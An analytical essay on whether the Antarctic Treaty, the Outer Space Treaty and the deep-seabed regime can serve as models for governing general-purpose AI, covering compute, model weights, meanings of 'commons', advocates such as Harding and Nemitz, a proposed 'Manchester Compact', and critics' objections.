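# Whether treaties for Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed can be a model for governing general-purpose AI

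## What the three treaties do, and what there is to govern in AI

Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed each have a treaty regime. Governments drew up these treaties between 1959 and 1982, before anyone had made much use of the three places. The treaties are place-based, meaning that their rules apply to whatever people do inside a defined area, rather than to a kind of weapon or trade. Some writers have proposed them as a model for governing general-purpose AI, that is, AI models that can do many civilian and military tasks and were not built for any one of them.

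Supporters of using these treaties as a model for AI point out that rival powers accepted limits on themselves in Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed during the Cold War. Critics answer that AI is software, not a place, and that private firms build it on the territory of states and anyone with a copy can run it. Others reply that the software needs chips and data centres, which inspectors can find and count. Judging between these arguments requires knowing what the treaties contain and which parts of AI a treaty could govern.

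### Antarctica

Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in June 1961. It covers everything south of 60° south latitude, including ice shelves, though states keep their ordinary rights on the high seas there. Because the boundary is a line of latitude, any ship's navigator can tell which side of it the ship is on.

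Within the area covered by the Antarctic Treaty, Article I permits activity for "peaceful purposes only". It rules out military bases and fortifications, manoeuvres, and the testing of any type of weapon. Soldiers and military equipment may still come to support research. Article V also bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

Ownership was a difficult issue in 1959 because seven of the twelve signatories had already claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. Article IV freezes the dispute. Signing the treaty neither renounces a claim nor obliges anyone to recognise one. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Chile and the United Kingdom could therefore sign while claiming the same peninsula, and the United States could sign while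 recognising neither claim. Schrogl (2018), in *Which Future for the “Global Commons”?*, sees a stabilising side effect, because every party has a reason to keep the treaty going if ending it would revive the old dispute and make new claims possible.

Any member of the United Nations may join the Antarctic Treaty, but joining does not by itself give a state a vote. The parties make decisions unanimously at consultative meetings, and a state that joined after the original signatories may send representatives to these only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for example by running a station or sending an expedition. Nobody needs a licence from an international body to go there. Instead, states notify one another in advance of expeditions by their ships or nationals, stations their nationals occupy, and any military personnel they plan to send.

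The consultative parties also carry out inspections. Under Article VII, each may appoint observers from among its own nationals, who have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". Observers may enter every station, examine its equipment, and inspect ships and aircraft where they load or unload. The consultative parties may also observe any area from the air at any time. While on duty, observers are subject only to the jurisdiction of their own country. Each party is thus inspected by other parties, including rivals, rather than by an international inspectorate, and the observers' reports go to the consultative meetings. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it agrees.

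### Outer space

In September 1960 President Eisenhower proposed applying the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space (Guido, *How the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 Influenced the Outer Space Treaty*). The result was the Outer Space Treaty, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 27 January 1967 and came into force that October. Race (2011), in *Policies for Scientific Exploration and Environmental Protection*, compares the two texts article by article and finds peaceful use, limits on sovereignty, freedom of research and access for observers in both, although the space treaty has not changed while the Antarctic one has grown into a system of about 200 agreements and measures.

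Guido describes both treaties as barring all territorial claims, which is right for space but not quite right for Antarctica, where the treaty froze existing claims. Article II of the space treaty makes outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation, or any other means. Its drafters had no old claims to freeze, since no one had yet landed on the Moon or any other celestial body. The boundary of the area it covers is vaguer than the Antarctic one, because none of its seventeen articles fixes the height at which space begins.

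Article IV restricts military activity far more on the Moon and other celestial bodies than in orbit around the Earth. Its rules for celestial bodies are almost the same as those for Antarctica. States may use these bodies only for peaceful purposes and may not build military bases, test weapons or hold military manoeuvres there. In orbit, the article bans only the placing of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so spy satellites and conventional weapons are lawful under it. Schrogl observes that the armed forces use space heavily, although no arms race had broken out there when he wrote.

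Under the Outer Space Treaty, every state may explore and use space freely. A company may too, but Article VI requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" and makes that state internationally responsible for what the company does. If a launch causes damage to another party, the launching state is liable.

The right to inspect is weaker than in Antarctica. Article XII opens stations, installations, equipment and vehicles to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity", which lawyers commonly take to mean that a state that refuses visits cannot demand them. Visitors must give reasonable advance notice. The article applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so it gives no right to inspect objects in orbit, which are most of what people use in space. Under Article X, states need only consider one another's requests to observe launches.

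### The deep seabed

Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, is much longer than either of these treaties and is the only one of the three to create an organisation that issues licences. It governs "the Area", the seabed and subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. According to the International Seabed Authority, the body in Jamaica that administers it, the Area covers about 54 per cent of the world's oceans, and its mineral deposits generally lie 4,000 to 6,000 metres down. The regime does not apply to the water above, which is high seas and open to the ships of every state.

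The United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area* begin with Article 136: "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." Under the articles that follow, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. Rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole. The Authority acts on mankind's behalf and must provide for the equitable sharing of the proceeds, with particular regard to developing countries. States may use the Area only for peaceful purposes.

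A company that wants to mine there needs a member state to sponsor it, in practice one whose nationality it holds or which effectively controls it. The company then submits a written plan of work. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews the plan, and the Council (36 member states) decides on it. An approved plan takes the form of a contract, which the Authority cannot revise or end at will. The sponsoring state must ensure that the company complies. If the company still breaks the rules and causes damage, the state is not liable if it took "all necessary and appropriate measures" to prevent this. The convention also provides for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm.

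The International Seabed Authority, rather than rival states, checks compliance. Article 153 gives it the right to inspect all installations in the Area that serve mining activities, and Article 162 requires its Council to set up a way to direct a staff of inspectors. Nobody knows yet how this would work with a real mine. In 2025 the Authority counted 31 contracts, all for exploration, with 21 contractors sponsored by 20 countries. It had approved no commercial mining, and its members were still negotiating the regulations that mining would need. The United States has never joined the convention, partly because of concerns about Part XI, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*.

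| | Antarctica | Outer space | Deep seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, 1982 |
| Area | Everything south of 60° south | Outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies | Seabed and subsoil beyond national jurisdiction |
| Ownership | Old claims frozen, no new ones | No national appropriation | Common heritage of mankind |
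| Forbidden | Military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions, radioactive waste | In orbit: weapons of mass destruction. On celestial bodies: also bases, manoeuvres, all weapons tests | Non-peaceful use; exploration or mining without an approved plan of work |
| Who may enter | Expeditions, after their state has given notice | All states; companies with their state's authorisation | The Enterprise, states, and miners with a sponsoring state and a contract |
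| Who checks | Observers from the consultative parties, anywhere, at any time | Other parties, on celestial bodies only, with notice and on a basis of reciprocity | Inspectors of the Authority, at mining installations |

### Two meanings of "commons"

Schrogl, like many others, groups Antarctica, outer space and the oceans beyond national waters as "global commons". The term causes much confusion because lawyers and economists use it to mean different things.

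In law, a commons is an area beyond national jurisdiction, while in economics it is a common-pool resource. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) sets out the two properties by which economists sort goods. Rivalry is whether one person's use leaves less for others, and excludability is whether anyone can keep others from using the good. Food is rivalrous and excludable, which makes it a private good. A navigation satellite's signal is neither, so it is a public good. A streaming subscription is excludable but not rivalrous, which makes it a club good. Fish stocks and groundwater are common-pool resources because they are rivalrous and it is hard to keep people from using them. Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" concerns this last group. He argued that when access is open to all, users will take too much unless the resource is divided into private property or regulated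 by a public authority. Elinor Ostrom later showed that users can often manage such a resource among themselves.

Something can fit one sense without fitting the other. Groundwater beneath a single country is a common-pool resource but lies wholly within national jurisdiction, while an area outside every jurisdiction can contain things that use does not deplete.

In January 2020 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, described space as a global commons. In April President Trump issued an executive order declaring that the United States does not view it as one. Goehring (2021), in *Why Isn't Outer Space a Global Commons?*, argues that the two statements need not conflict. Soldiers and diplomats use the term to mean that nobody owns a domain, so they are free to go there. In debates about resources, it suggests shared ownership and therefore limits on what a mining company may keep, and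 the order meant to reject that suggestion. Goehring gives the example of the ocean, where one speaker may call the high seas a commons because everyone is free to use them, while another may call the seabed a commons because nobody is free to take its resources for himself.

Calling something a common resource does not settle its legal regime or who should run it. A hunting ground that many people share, for example, may have a public or a private owner. *How Simple Terms Mislead Us* (Hertzfeld, Weeden and Johnson, 2015) points out that neither "global commons" nor "common pool resources" appears in the space treaties, and Martinez and Johnson add that no negotiated legal definition of a global commons exists. They also note that the Outer Space Treaty makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", but not space itself, and a freedom to use something is much less than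 a share in owning it.

The choice of label still has consequences. Schrogl considers cyberspace, which some people call a fourth global commons. If governments treat it as telecommunications, the existing telecommunications union and its rules apply; if they treat it as critical infrastructure, the precedents are systems such as the power grid. The three treaties become relevant only if governments treat it as an area without a state. The same holds for AI, and it is best to begin with what AI consists of.

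### What an AI rule could attach to

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Human expertise brings the three together. During training, a program repeatedly runs data through a large network of numbers, called weights, and adjusts them slightly to improve the network's output. Running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to write a computer program, is called inference.

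Developers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a trillion weights that trains on ten trillion tokens would need around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inference takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model needs about 2 × 10¹⁵. (Many models use only a fraction of their weights at each step, which lowers both figures by the same factor.) The training run therefore uses as much compute as about thirty billion answers, and a service with a billion users reaches that total once each user has received thirty. A rule that counted only training compute would leave out a large part of the activity.

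This process offers at least seven things for a rule to attach to.

| | Is it a physical thing? | Where does it sit? | Can someone copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Mostly in data centres, on some state's territory; movable | No, each one has to come out of a factory |
| Data centres | Yes | At a fixed site with a large power supply | No, a second one means building again |
| Training runs | No, an event on physical machines | In one data centre, or in several that work together | Not as such, though others with the same inputs can repeat one |
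| Weights | No, a file | On any storage device, in any country | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Deployed services | No, software running on physical machines | In the provider's data centres, with users anywhere | Only by someone who has the weights and enough chips |
| Uses | No, acts | Wherever the user and the people affected are | Others can imitate them |
| Firms | No, legal persons with staff and offices | Under the law of the state of registration, often with branches elsewhere | No, though staff can leave and found another |

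The main difference in this table is between the hardware and the weights. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, as Sastry and colleagues describe, and this equipment is bulky and uses a lot of electricity. The trained model is a file, and at two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Sastry and colleagues therefore class trained models with data and algorithms as easy to share and hard to control, and treat hardware as the exception.

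In economists' classification of goods, chips are private goods, since two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once and the owner can exclude others. Model weights that a firm keeps to itself are more like a club good, because the firm decides who gets access but running more copies does not deplete the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models are, roughly speaking, public goods. None of these is a common-pool resource, so anyone who calls AI a commons must mean it in the legal sense or in some looser sense of shared ownership, or be referring to something other than models and chips.

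Regulating services also controls less of a model's use when its weights are open. A firm that keeps the weights on its own computers receives every request from its users, so it can record requests, refuse some of them or close accounts, and a government can require it to do so. Anyone with enough chips can alter an open-weight model and run it privately without a provider, and the publisher cannot recall the copies.

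Uses are the hardest of the seven to tie to a place or an object. General-purpose AI is dual-use, meaning the same model serves civilian and military ends, or harmless and harmful ones. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to get in, and the chips running it look the same in either case. Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised systems, including some military ones, may pose serious risks with little compute, and that rules about compute would probably have to leave these to other measures.

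The treaties already cover some things that resemble what there is to govern in AI. Observers in Antarctica inspect stations and equipment, and the seabed inspectors are to inspect mining installations; a data centre is also a physical site that inspectors could visit. The space and seabed regimes cover companies too, and always require a state to authorise or sponsor them. Model weights have no such counterpart. The treaties do deal with one thing that people can copy, which is knowledge, but the parties agreed to spread it. Under Article III of the Antarctic Treaty, they are to exchange scientific results and make them freely available. Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, they are to inform the public and the world's scientists about their activities as far as is practicable. Under Article 144 of the seabed rules, the Authority is to encourage the transfer of technology to developing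 states. Negotiators who wanted to keep dangerous weights from spreading would have to write the opposite kind of clause themselves.

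## The case for the treaties as a model

Writers who recommend these treaties as a model for AI focus on how rival governments came to agree at all, and on which features of the texts (their brevity, their binding force, a court) might work for another subject. They mostly say little about what a rule would apply to.

### Short principles, agreed early

The best-known advocate is Verity Harding, a former global head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, in the middle of the Cold War and two years before anyone walked on the Moon. She finds similar conditions around AI: the advance may be enormous, nobody knows when or how it will come, people fear what could go wrong, and the great powers distrust one another. She uses the treaty to answer the many people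 in AI who conclude that governments could not agree even on general principles, and argues that the world was at least as dangerous in 1967.

She attributes the treaty's success to its limited nature, which she calls "a feature and not a flaw". In her account, the drafters wrote down what they could agree on without waiting until they could predict the rest, so a framework was in place when the first astronauts landed on the Moon. The order of events supports her. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration of similar principles in 1963, the treaty made them binding in 1967, and separate agreements on the rescue of astronauts, liability for damage and the registration of spacecraft followed between 1968 and 1975.

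Harding does not think the treaty will last as a framework for the future. It does not help with space debris or preparations for satellite warfare, and its drafters did not expect the technology to become so cheap or companies to be able to afford it. She arguably concedes too much about companies, because the drafters knew that firms were coming, though not how large they would become. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments and the United States wanted to let firms in, so they compromised on a clause that makes each state supervise its own companies. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) objects that private interests now drive space exploration, and that one man, Elon Musk, dominates the American programme while also being a leading figure in AI. An AI treaty would have to begin with private interests already dominant. Chesterman notes that industry released all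 but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index tracked in 2022.

The Outer Space Treaty was early only with respect to the activities it banned. When it was signed in January 1967, satellites had been in orbit for nine years, and the United States and the Soviet Union were using them to photograph each other's territory. The treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, which neither side had, but let both continue everything they were already doing in space.

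Attempts at international control went worse where governments were already using a technology. Chesterman also reviews Waqar Zaidi's history of the campaigns, mostly British and American, to remove aviation and atomic energy from national control between 1920 and 1950. Both campaigns failed and led only to more modest oversight of civil aviation and civil nuclear power. If timing explains the difference, the lesson of 1967 applies more to what AI developers have not yet done than to what they already do routinely.

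Harding returned to the subject in her book *AI Needs You*, which draws on the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the early internet, and rejects the usual comparison with the atomic bomb. According to Chesterman, she describes AI as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", as space was in the mid-twentieth century. He thinks this is an exaggeration, because neither space nor AI was ever free of existing law.

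She finds IVF more like AI than space is, though. Britain permitted research on human embryos under licence and forbade it after the fourteenth day. This national law bound laboratories on the state's own territory, and in this respect it is much closer to AI than the space treaty is. But it doesn't show how rival states might come to trust one another, which is the reason for looking at space in the first place. She also explains the space treaty largely by the willingness of three American presidents, Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, to weigh cooperation against defence. She wrote in the book that the political will for anything similar was missing.

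Quartz, reporting on Harding's argument, also credited the space treaty with being specific. International statements about AI tend to be vague. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declares that "AI should benefit people and the planet", which is so broad that a government could hardly break it. The space treaty says that military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies "shall be forbidden", so a government can tell whether it has complied. The treaty was useful because it combined a narrow scope with definite bans, and an AI agreement that copied only its brevity and general tone would lose that usefulness.

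Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz he doubted that a treaty would be enough. He wanted a standing body that could adjust the rules, because he thought those written at the outset would be wrong or go out of date. He added that businesses were already using algorithms everywhere, whereas rockets in the 1960s were rare.

### A binding convention with a court

Paul Nemitz, a lawyer who spent much of his career at the European Commission, prefers the law of the sea as a model. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn also count it among the better models. In his speech at the AI International Accord Roundtable, Nemitz called it the biggest binding convention of the United Nations, and he thinks any global accord on AI needs wide membership. He was also struck by how little anyone knew about the sea when states agreed to regulate it. It covers 70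 per cent of the planet, and parts of it are so deep that nobody had seen the bottom. States still agreed on binding principles because they expected mining and other industries to arrive and wanted to avoid conflict when they did. They also set up a court and a system for settling disputes, which in his view works fairly well.

Nemitz wants AI rules to go beyond the OECD's non-binding principles and the many ethics codes, because he does not expect voluntary principles to restrain power. He sees AI as a matter of power, both between states and over individuals.

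Nemitz and Harding both admire governments for legislating ahead of events, but they give negotiators nearly opposite advice. The space treaty has seventeen articles, while the Convention on the Law of the Sea has 320, plus annexes. Negotiators worked on the Convention from 1973 to 1982, and it came into force only in 1994, when a further agreement softened the seabed rules that industrial countries had refused to accept. The whole process took twenty-one years, which is longer than large language models have existed. A government that takes Nemitz's advice gets institutions and enforceable duties, but it will probably have to wait a long time for them.

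Despite the convention's wide membership, the United States never joined, and an AI accord without the United States would leave out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The convention also lets a state exempt disputes about its military activities from compulsory settlement, and when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, China took no part and rejected the 2016 ruling. A tribunal of this kind can settle many disputes about fishing, shipping and detained vessels. It would be least useful in a dispute between great powers over a military use of AI, which is the kind of dispute an accord would most need it to settle.

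A 2023 essay on the international-relations blog The Duck of Minerva also argues that the sea is a better guide than nuclear weapons. Its looser argument is that much of the world's data travels through undersea cables, that data is abundant like the ocean, and that over centuries people made rules for ships, ports and pollution in a place where they had once imagined monsters. The essay acknowledges that this sometimes went badly. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, but its navy could not police the South Atlantic, and the trade continued. The essay also mentions flags of convenience, by which a shipowner registers a vessel in a foreign country, often one with light rules. It treats this practice as part of the order at sea, but for AI it looks more like a warning, because a company can move its registration more easily than a fleet can. One reader commented that AI, unlike the ocean,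 is made by people, who could simply regulate what they build.

### AI itself as a commons

Other writers go beyond borrowing from the treaties and call AI itself a commons. They use the word in at least three ways, none of which matches its legal meaning of an area beyond national jurisdiction.

Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, argue that AI "should be governed as a global commons". They divide its risks into social, planetary and safety risks, which they say worsen one another and share root causes, such as the pursuit of monopoly power over AI. They conclude that governments need to act on all three together, and can do so through data, energy and computing power. A commons here is something whose effects reach everyone. Some earth scientists similarly use "planetary commons" to include the natural systems that keep the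 Earth habitable as well as the regions that nobody owns. Such a commons can lie inside a state, as a rainforest does. This broader meaning makes the label easier to apply to AI, but the label is then no longer a reason to model AI governance on the Antarctic or seabed treaties. Closer precedents would be agreements on climate or pollution, under which states limit what they do at home.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, takes the word "commons" from Elinor Ostrom's work on resources that users manage themselves. He divides AI's inputs into data, compute, models, knowledge and energy, and says that each can be a commons in her sense. Copying a model or a dataset doesn't use it up, but he argues that maintaining it takes money and labour, which can run short. Somebody has to store the data, document it, track its origins and defend its licence. A group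 that lets its members take without contributing will therefore have trouble maintaining its models and datasets.

Ostrom's first design principle for lasting commons is a clear boundary around both the resource and the people entitled to use it. Garrido-Merchán thinks an AI commons, though not a place, can have one because its members can define what they pool and who belongs. But such a boundary only binds people who have chosen to join. His examples are data cooperatives, publicly funded supercomputers and BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model. A group like that can expel a member who breaks its rules, but it can do little about a rival power that never wanted to belong. He also distinguishes a commons from a regulator on the grounds that people who live under a commons' rules can help change them, so he is describing an alternative to control by states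 rather than a treaty between them.

*AI as commons*, an essay in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, uses "commons" to mean community ownership. It argues that AI tools and infrastructure "must belong to communities, not monopolies", that communities should control how developers use their data for training, and that public bodies should buy from projects under democratic control. Open weights alone would not meet these demands, because companies increasingly take up open-source models for their own ends. Of the three treaties, only the seabed regime has anything comparable, a rule that rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole. Governments made that rule before anyone had mined the deep seabed, so they had no owner to displace. With AI, they would have to take models and data centres from the firms that already own them, or build new ones at public expense.

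### What would carry over

Harding, Nemitz, Khan and the people who speak of a commons want to borrow different features of the treaties. Considering each feature separately is useful because a negotiator could adopt one without the others.

| Feature | Where the treaties have it | Who recommends it for AI | What an AI agreement would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared purpose, such as peaceful use or the benefit of all | All three | Harding | A way to apply it to software with civilian and military uses |
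| A few general principles, settled early | Outer space | Harding | Agreement on what the principles forbid in practice |
| A definite ban | Bases and weapons tests in Antarctica and on the Moon; weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Quartz | Something rivals are willing to give up and others can recognise |
| Binding rules and a tribunal | Law of the sea | Nemitz | Consent of the states where the leading developers are |
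| A standing body that makes rules or grants licences | Deep seabed | Khan, in Quartz | Authority over firms on a state's own territory |

These features do not include a territorial boundary, which is the advocates' best answer to the objection that AI has no location. Parties can promise peaceful use, accept a court or create a licensing body without first agreeing on where AI is. The last column is harder for advocates to answer, because geography explains much of what it lists for Antarctica and space. A base on the Moon is easy to recognise, and an authority for the seabed takes little away from any government.

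Antarctica is the least popular of the three as a model. Few writers, if any, have proposed an Antarctic-style agreement for AI, even though the Antarctic Treaty has by far the strongest inspection rights. Perhaps those who care most about inspection have turned to arms control for their examples. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes to stop the development of AI that could destroy humanity. Its preamble recalls earlier arms control and non-proliferation agreements and recognises that the treaty's stability depends on the parties being able to verify one another's compliance. The notes cite nuclear, chemical and naval treaties.

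The draft would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example would need about sixty times that much. Such a ban is as definite as anything in the space treaty, but developers would have to stop something they already do, which neither power had to do in 1967.

### How space law borrowed from the sea and the ice

The history of space law is evidence that law made for one domain can serve in a very different one, which critics of the comparison often assume is impossible. Peterson (1997), in *The use of analogies in developing outer space law*, studied how its makers borrowed from the law of the high seas and Antarctica. Space differs greatly from both, yet the borrowing is easy to see in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. No state may own space, just as no state may own the high seas. A spacecraft stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered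 it, as a ship remains under that of its flag state. States must help astronauts in distress, as captains must help sailors. The rules on bases and weapons tests on the Moon came from the Antarctic Treaty almost word for word.

Governments compared space to the sea because freedom of passage suited them better, not because the physical facts required it. Aviation law was at least as obvious an analogy, since a rocket passes through the air on its way up. Under aviation law, every state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above it. If governments had extended that rule upwards, each satellite would have needed permission from every country beneath its path. If the choice of analogy is partly a choice of policy, governments could also choose to treat AI as a matter of common concern, whatever its physical form.

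One objection is that the sea, the ice, the air and outer space are all places, and AI is not. A rule about ships could be adapted for spacecraft because both are vehicles that leave one state's territory and travel where no state is sovereign. Some of these rules would also work for AI. A state could register models or developers and take responsibility for them, much as it does for spacecraft. The rule against ownership would not work, because firms already own their models and keep them on territory that some state governs.

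The borrowing may not have worked well even between places. *Treating Outer Space Like a Place* (Mendenhall, 2018) lists airspace, the seabed, the high seas and Antarctica as the domains from which space law has drawn, and argues for rejecting such analogies and treating space as its own kind of place. For half a century people have held up the Antarctic Treaty as an inspiration for governing the Arctic, but no comparable Arctic treaty exists. Although the two regions are physically very similar, states own the land in the Arctic and hold rights over much of the seabed. AI is like the Arctic in this respect. Peterson's history shows that a rule made for one kind of place can be applied to another when no state has sovereignty in either, but governing AI this way would mean applying the rule where states do have sovereignty. Advocates can more safely take from this history the purpose of an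 agreement and the way to reach it.

### The Manchester Compact

The British government is trying to get countries to agree on principles first. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind one core principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

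Burnham's method is very close to the one Harding recommends, although his announcement does not mention Antarctica, outer space or the law of the sea and gives no sign that he took any of them as a model. A head of government takes the lead, the principles are few, and the details come later, in this case as international standards on which Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposals before the next G20 meeting. The timing also fits, because Burnham wants agreement before AI can improve itself without human direction, which he called a dangerous tipping point. Of the things a treaty might forbid, this kind of self-improvement is perhaps the nearest equivalent to the unbuilt Moon base, because governments could renounce it before anyone depended on it.

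The compact is weaker than Nemitz would want because the G20 issues declarations and cannot make law. The G20 already adopted AI principles in 2019. Reporting incidents and admitting independent experts would go beyond a general statement of values, but the announcement leaves open who the experts would be, whether they could enter a laboratory in another country, and what would happen to a developer that refused.

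"Control" is also much harder to observe than a weapon or a base. From outside, a company whose researchers direct thousands of AI agents looks the same as one whose researchers no longer do. Even an honest developer might struggle to show it was keeping the promise. The AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

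For decades the lack of inspection in orbit mattered little. A missile on the ground was cheaper and more accurate than a bomb in orbit, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much reason to cheat. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied it, and the treaty gave no party the right to inspect objects in orbit. The 1967 treaty does show that bitter rivals can bind themselves early to a few clear rules, which is evidence against the view that such an agreement on AI is impossible in principle. But those rivals were giving up something they hardly wanted, while the United States and China want powerful AI very much. Each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise to hold back, and the space treaty's rules for orbit do not provide one.

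## The case against: AI is not a place

Critics can object that Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed are places, and AI is not. That is true, but a difference counts against the comparison only where some part of a treaty worked because of a feature that AI lacks. Outer space also differs from Antarctica, yet the 1967 Outer Space Treaty copied the Antarctic ban on military bases. The objection covers at least seven differences, some more important than others.

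### Seven differences

The Antarctic Treaty applies south of a fixed line, 60° south. AI development has no comparable boundary, so negotiators have to define one, by the size of a training run or by what a model can do. Defenders can answer that a treaty can last without a precise boundary, since the Outer Space Treaty never fixed where space begins and has lasted almost sixty years. They can also point to numerical thresholds, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But as algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could reach the ability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP with about 1.25 × 10²³, well within the limit. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold to restrict the same abilities.

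AI developers also work on land that states already govern. The same obstacle exists in the Arctic, which still has no treaty like Antarctica's. Another obstacle there, according to Musto (2019) in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, is that Russian and American nuclear submarines have patrolled Arctic waters for decades. In 2008 five Arctic states, including Russia and the United States, declared that the Arctic Ocean needed no comprehensive new legal regime.

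Defenders of the treaty model can reply that sovereignty didn't stop Latin American governments from agreeing in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their own countries. Musto reports that their diplomats were dismissive of the Antarctic Treaty, which had denuclearised an area "of eternal snow", while theirs covered a densely populated region. These governments had no nuclear weapons to give up, and nobody had any in Antarctica, whereas the submarines were already patrolling the Arctic. Two cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that how much states already rely on AI matters more than whose territory it is on.

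Few countries could reach the three places when the treaties were written. In January 1967 only the Soviet Union, the United States and France had put a satellite into orbit with their own rockets. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts the bans on weapons on the Moon and in Antarctica among the successes of arms control, and gives AI's wide availability as one reason it would be harder to control. But while anyone with enough suitable chips can run or alter an open-weight model, only a few firms can train a leading one. A treaty that covered only the training of leading models might depend on about as few governments as the space treaty did.

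AI development is also hard to see. An expedition to Antarctica needs ships, fuel and buildings, which stand out against the ice. Someone outside a data centre can tell that it uses a lot of electricity, but not whether its chips are training a model, answering customers or forecasting the weather. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can nevertheless constrain the development and deployment of the most advanced models in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If this is right, an inspector would learn more from a company's records than from its buildings.

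Nothing in the three treaties resembles the copying of model weights. A state that builds an illegal base in Antarctica can remove it, and observers can confirm that it is gone. When someone copies a model's weights, the owner still has the original and may never notice, and no inspector could later confirm that every copy had been deleted. A rule against spreading weights may therefore fail permanently the first time someone breaks it.

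Defenders answer that a copied file does nothing until someone runs it, and that a treaty could regulate who runs it and how. Such rules would work better against a large service than against a small group, because running a model can take little hardware. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up two terabytes, so eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. Two ordinary AI servers contain more chips than that.

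The same AI system can serve harmless and harmful ends, a property *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* calls "omni-use". The drafters of the Antarctic Treaty faced a mild form of this problem, since a naval icebreaker can carry scientists or soldiers. They solved it by allowing military equipment for peaceful work. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich rejects the common belief that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She is a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Governments had to negotiate the line, and she finds that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved a dispute about where it was.

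They could presumably negotiate one for AI as well, but this is easier for some subjects than others. Chesterman remarks that the unusually clear goal of fertility treatment, enabling people to have a child, made it easier to debate and set limits on what went beyond it. General-purpose AI has no single goal. Even if governments agreed on a line, inspectors might not be able to tell which side of it a piece of work was on.

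Finally, companies do most AI development. A review of Harding's book on Exeter Cathedral's website, *Book Review*, judges AI much harder to regulate than outer space because technology companies, rather than states, are driving it. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, objects to international law more generally because it puts the burden on states and tends to overlook the companies' motives and power. He takes an example from the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun, in which a company has people label its data in one country, tests its algorithms in another and sells the product in several more. In that case, no single government can see the whole business.

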